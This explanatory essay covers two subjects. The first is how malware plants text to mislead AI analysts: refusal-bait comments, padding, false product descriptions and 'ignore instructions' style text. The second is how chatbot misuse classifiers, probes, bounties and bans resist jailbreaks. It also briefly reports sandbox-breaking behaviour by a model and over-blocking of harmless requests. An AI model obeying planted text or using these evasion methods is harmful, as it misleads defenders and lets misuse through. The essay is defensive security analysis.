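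In August 2026 the security company ESET reported a trick that it named GuardBreaker, in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a request that language models are trained to refuse. If a model refused and stopped there, it would never reach the malicious code. ESET doesn't say whether this worked. The trick can work even if the model never labels the script safe, provided the system treats files without a verdict as safe.

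ESET also describes a software package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can read. Senders of phishing emails have tried something similar by hiding a newsletter, or in one case a romance novel, in letters too small for a person to see. This is the spammers' old trick of adding innocent words. A researcher at the email security company Sublime Security told IT Brew that he had not seen it work.

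### How much the planted text helps

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs code for websites on its own servers, found a script with thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that it was safe. For its *Threat report* (2026), the company added similar comments to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and showed the scripts to seven language models.

The report's headline result mostly compares large files with small ones. Detection fell from 67% to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to about 98% or more when they made up over a quarter. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, and the models missed most of the large files even without planted comments. They detected 94% of unaltered scripts under 100 kilobytes and 18% of those over 3 megabytes.

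Adding 20 comments to the same scripts left the average detection rate across the seven models at about 67% to 68%. One model's rate fell from 90% to 67%, but others improved. With 1,000 comments, the average rose to about 75%, so a large amount of reassuring text tended to make the scripts easier to detect. Burying malicious code in a large amount of ordinary code hid it much better than asking the model to ignore it.

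The broadest review of real samples is *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos. It examines 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the model's answer in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. An attacker couldn't depend on that, but adding a comment takes little effort. The sample doesn't show how common such malware is, because Talos found it by searching for text meant to steer a model.

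Malware writers also copy one another. Fetterman found one comment word for word in nine other scripts from at least four sources. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced another piece of text to an instructor in authorised attack testing. That text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

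This copying helps defenders. Malware can keep its code encrypted until it runs, but text meant for a language model has to be readable. The text also does nothing when the program runs, so an honest programmer has little reason to include it. Fetterman therefore argues that a command aimed at an AI analyst is itself evidence of malice, and Talos searches for such text to find new malware.

### A false story instead of a command

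Fetterman's argument is strongest for text that is obviously an instruction. An attacker can also add text that contains no instruction and looks like ordinary product information. This text is just as readable but much harder to recognise as an attack.

Choi and colleagues tested this on 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. When they added direct commands, Gemini classified none of the programs as harmless. When they instead added a coherent false description of the program as a legitimate security product, it classified 30 of the 35 as harmless. The description worked because real security products also monitor other programs, which gave an innocent explanation for the suspicious features still in the model's input. It worked less often on 40 Linux programs, many of which behaved like malware for hijacking home devices, and Gemini classified 16 of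 the 40 as harmless.

Two newer models did much better. Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 rated any of the 35 Windows programs harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, usually as "suspicious". A lower rating can still delay an investigation. But Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them less than malicious even before the false story was added.

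### Keeping evidence apart from instructions

The easiest defence is to mark where each piece of text came from. In the log study, tags cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%. They helped much less when attacks on summaries imitated the structure of a log, perhaps because an intruder who can copy a log's layout can also write something that looks like a closing tag. Pandey and Bhujang recommend converting the contents of each field so that the model can't mistake them for markup, and showing analysts which parts an outsider supplied.

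Marking the source of a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. Choi and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to check what it can before the model sees the file. For example, a Windows program from a known company usually carries a digital signature that software can verify. The model would then receive the maker's name given in the file, with a note on whether the signature confirms or contradicts it.

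They didn't test this, but they tested a simpler alternative, a prompt telling Gemini to treat every description a file contains of itself as unproven. The prompt reduced the number of malicious programs misclassified as harmless from 29 to 15 out of 35. The test included no harmless programs, so we can't tell from it whether the prompt would also lead Gemini to flag genuine security products, which contain similar descriptions.

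Cloudflare suggests deleting comments before a model reads a script. This is easy because the script runs the same without them, but it also removes the evidence that Talos looks for. A security team can avoid losing that evidence by searching the comments before deleting them. Logs are harder to clean because the address an intruder requested may contain both the injected text and the only trace of the attack.

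Restricting the model's answers makes them easier to check but doesn't make them right, as the 33% and 38% in the log study show. A more elaborate version has the model list claims about a file and leaves the verdict to a fixed formula. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, gives each claim a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and computes

score = Σ (weight of the claim's category × multiplier for its severity).

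A claim of suspicious system functions, for instance, has a weight of 2.2, which the highest severity multiplies by 1.5, adding 3.3 points to the score. An analyst can see which claims produced the verdict and can change the formula without running the model again. But on 1,195 files, all six models were less accurate with the formula than when they gave a verdict directly, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. The formula also gives signs of innocence a weight of −1.5. If a false story leads the model to list such signs, they will lower the score, just as good words lowered the scores of spam.

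Pandey and Bhujang would also require the model to cite the fields that support any harmless verdict. Software could then reject a verdict that is based on something the intruder typed. They haven't tested this, and it would help little with omissions, because a summary that leaves out an attack contains no claim about it to check.

A check for omissions shouldn't depend on the model. Asking the same model to look again is a weak check because the model reads the same evidence and, as Choi notes, may repeat its mistakes. A signature rule that searches the original log for a known attack is better, because a false claim of authority elsewhere in the log doesn't affect it. Software can then compare the summary with the rules' matches, as it could with the blood pressure readings, though this would still miss an attack that has no rule.

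ESET advises that no single model should have the authority to declare code safe, and that a refusal or missing answer should trigger further checks. This would defeat GuardBreaker even if it worked on the model. Pandey and Bhujang want a person to review the evidence before a model's output stops a serious alert from going further. But dismissing false alarms is one of the most useful things these models do. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms in Jajodia's test, which would save no time if a person had to check every one. It makes sense to reserve human review for alerts where a missed attack would do serious damage, or where a rule and the model disagree.

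## Classifiers that screen chatbot traffic for misuse

Chatbot users can type instructions straight to a language model, whereas malware writers have to hide theirs in a file and hope that a model reads it. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making chemical weapons, but some users get past this training with a jailbreak. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, 86% of jailbreak attempts worked on a model with no other protection.

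Some developers use separate classifiers to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A classifier can block a reply even after a jailbreak has worked on the chatbot. Developers can also retrain the classifier without changing the chatbot, and offer the same chatbot with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released as two products. The public gets Fable, which has all the safeguards, while a small group of security teams gets Mythos, which has some safeguards removed.

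### Written rules as training data

A classifier needs labelled examples, and a company can't wait to collect them from thousands of real requests for weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write the examples instead. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

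A language model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team had these examples translated and reworded, and added known types of jailbreak, so that the classifier would recognise the same request in another language, in different words or inside a jailbreak. The team also used a model to invent new attacks. Finally, it mixed in harmless requests from contractors.

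The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples about chemistry could easily learn to treat any mention of a chemical as a bad sign. It would then block pharmacists and schoolchildren. Written rules also let developers respond more quickly to a new threat, by adding a category and generating examples before anyone has tried it.

Sharma's team trained two classifiers in this way. One reads the request before the chatbot answers. The other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops there. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

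### Results and costs in 2025

The team's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need answers to many questions to make a weapon and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would help them much less.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, set them ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the one apparent success, the classifier had worked, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after it triggered.

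This prototype refused far more ordinary requests than later versions did, so the team built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. These fairly modest increases don't apply to the prototype, which was the version that withstood the long human test. In another bounty programme, participants found one universal jailbreak.

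### Judging a reply together with its request

Further tests showed a weakness in using two classifiers that each see only half of the conversation. A reply can look harmless without the request that prompted it, and a request can look harmless until the reply brings its parts together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the reply alongside it.

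Disguising a request makes the chatbot's answers less accurate, because it has to process the disguise as well as the question. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but it got 49% under one attack of this kind and 32% under another. This is only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers can look for better ones.

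The team again paid people to attack the designs, this time with eight questions, to compare them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the two separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every reply.

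### A cheap classifier in front of a costly one

Nearly all chatbot traffic is harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of it. A cascade puts a cheap classifier first and sends on only what looks suspicious. Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange and passes 5% of traffic to a second stage that costs 50. The average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units,

compared with 50 for using the second stage on everything.

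The drawback is that a harmful exchange has to set off both stages. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of the ones it receives, the cascade's recall is

0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94%.

This multiplication works only if the 95% was measured on the exchanges that the first stage passes on. If it was measured on all harmful exchanges, the overall recall depends on how many of the same exchanges both stages miss. Here the overlap hardly matters, since the overall recall must lie between 94% and 95%. For stages with recalls of 80% and 70%, it could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

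A harmless exchange is also refused only if both stages flag it. If the first stage sends 5% of harmless exchanges to the second, and the second blocks 1% of those, only 0.05% are refused. Developers can therefore make the first stage very sensitive, because most of its false alarms use a little computing time and users never notice them.

In the first cascade that Cunningham's team built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The whole cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer model and better engineering, since the new second stage alone used a third as much compute as the exchange classifier. OpenAI has also used a cascade, in which the first stage checks only whether the traffic concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

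### Reading the chatbot's activations

The next change made the first stage almost free. As a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, and normally throws them away afterwards. Cunningham's team used these numbers as the input to a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where each a is an activation, each w is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. The spam filters of the early 2000s used the same kind of sum, but they had only the words to go on. A probe can use whatever the chatbot has already worked out about what the words mean. For one mid-sized open model, the team calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

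The probe is harder to train than the formula suggests, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss weapons, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't stop a reply. They then let each token count towards the training error in proportion to

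exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ),

where sₜ is the averaged score at token t and the sum covers every token u in the exchange. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation counts heavily against it, which makes sense because a single alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

The team tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testing, and only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did nearly as well as the cascade's second stage, although it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the second stage worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate language models, whose mistakes overlapped more. Anthropic argues that activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a chatbot's replies. The 7,000 exchanges are weak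 evidence for this, because they were recordings and the attackers couldn't adapt to the probe.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

The table compares the four designs. The cost column sets the team's own version of the 2025 design at 100.

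| Design | Running cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing for the final system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

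The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system scored without blocking anything. Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, which may include real attacks. The rate alone also doesn't give the system's precision, the share of refusals that are correct. If ten queries in a million were real attempts to get weapons information, at least 490 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

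Human testing of the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning that no single attack got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers did find one high-risk vulnerability. It must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions, because that rating required more than five and the attack didn't work on all of them. It would arguably count as a universal jailbreak under the definition used elsewhere in the paper, which requires success on a majority of questions. Language models graded the answers against a checklist of details for each question, so an answer with less than half the detail could still contain some dangerous information.

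There is only weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier cascade. If the two were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 50% chance of testers finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The chatbot behind the classifiers had also changed. It is safer to conclude that the team greatly reduced the compute the classifiers need without making them noticeably easier to break. Given enough time, skilled attackers who know a published defence have usually found a way past it, as outside experts did with this team's earlier cascade.

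### Bounties, bans and retraining

Since some attacks will succeed, a developer needs to hear about them early and respond quickly. A bounty gives people a reason to report a jailbreak they might otherwise use, sell or post online. Cunningham's team offered up to $35,000, with more money for attacks that worked on more questions and got more detailed answers, which encouraged testers to look for the most dangerous ones. Bounties also test the whole product, and a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault that let 128 extra tokens through.

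A bounty programme can reveal only the attacks its participants think of in the time they have. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 after internal testing and an outside bounty programme. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Within weeks, someone had a jailbreak technique serious enough to prompt US export controls.

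By 1 July, Fable 5 was available again with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The main benefit of rapid retraining is that an attack that took a lot of work to find may stop working a few weeks later. However, as with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, this result applies only to an attack the developers already knew about.

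A provider can ban an account on evidence that no single conversation contains. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking group that wanted help with malware. ChatGPT refused the direct requests, so the group asked for individually harmless pieces of code and assembled them itself. A classifier that screens one exchange at a time would have had little reason to flag any of these requests. OpenAI noticed that a few accounts kept improving the same code across conversations. A banned user can open a new account, but he has to start again and may reveal himself by continuing the same project.

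Looking for such patterns requires storing people's conversations. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to find new attacks and reduce false alarms. Anthropic says it won't train models on this data. With earlier models, paying customers could opt out of data storage, an option some regulated industries require.

Another trade-off is how much to tell users. When one of Fable 5's classifiers for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity is triggered, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. The notice is fair to honest users, but it gives attackers the kind of feedback that Graham-Cumming's spammer got from remote images. Anthropic gives no such notice when it limits Fable 5's help to people who seem to be building a competing model.

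### False alarms and a pause on releases

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and said they would catch some harmless requests. It put the share of sessions with an alarm at less than 5% on average, so the rate could be much higher than the 0.05% of queries in Cunningham's study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover much more than weapons. Getting an answer from an older model is also less annoying than a refusal, but a biologist who pays for the best model can reasonably complain if they keep getting the older one.

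*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks can fall without weakening the safeguards if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If Anthropic had only raised the thresholds, the classifiers would also have missed more attacks.

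Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

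This doesn't contradict what Anthropic said about Fable 5.2, because how good the classifiers need to be depends on the model they protect. Suppose one attack in a thousand gets through. If a new model makes each successful attack ten times as harmful, the classifiers can let through only one in ten thousand to keep the expected harm the same. A classifier that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if it still blocks the same share of attacks.

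### Removing the skill from the model

Separate classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, can run it without them. Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases such models, tried instead to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept its general programming skills.

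On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model could still do most of the tasks, probably because a good programmer knows much of what a hacker needs. A jailbreak can't bring out a skill that a model lacks, and removing a skill causes no false alarms, but a partly removed skill can still be misused.

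Removal also affects honest users, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the version with fewer safeguards. Moonshot can't make such exceptions with a single set of public weights. People who download the model can also train it further, perhaps on the material Moonshot removed. Moonshot can't ban them or update the copies they already have.
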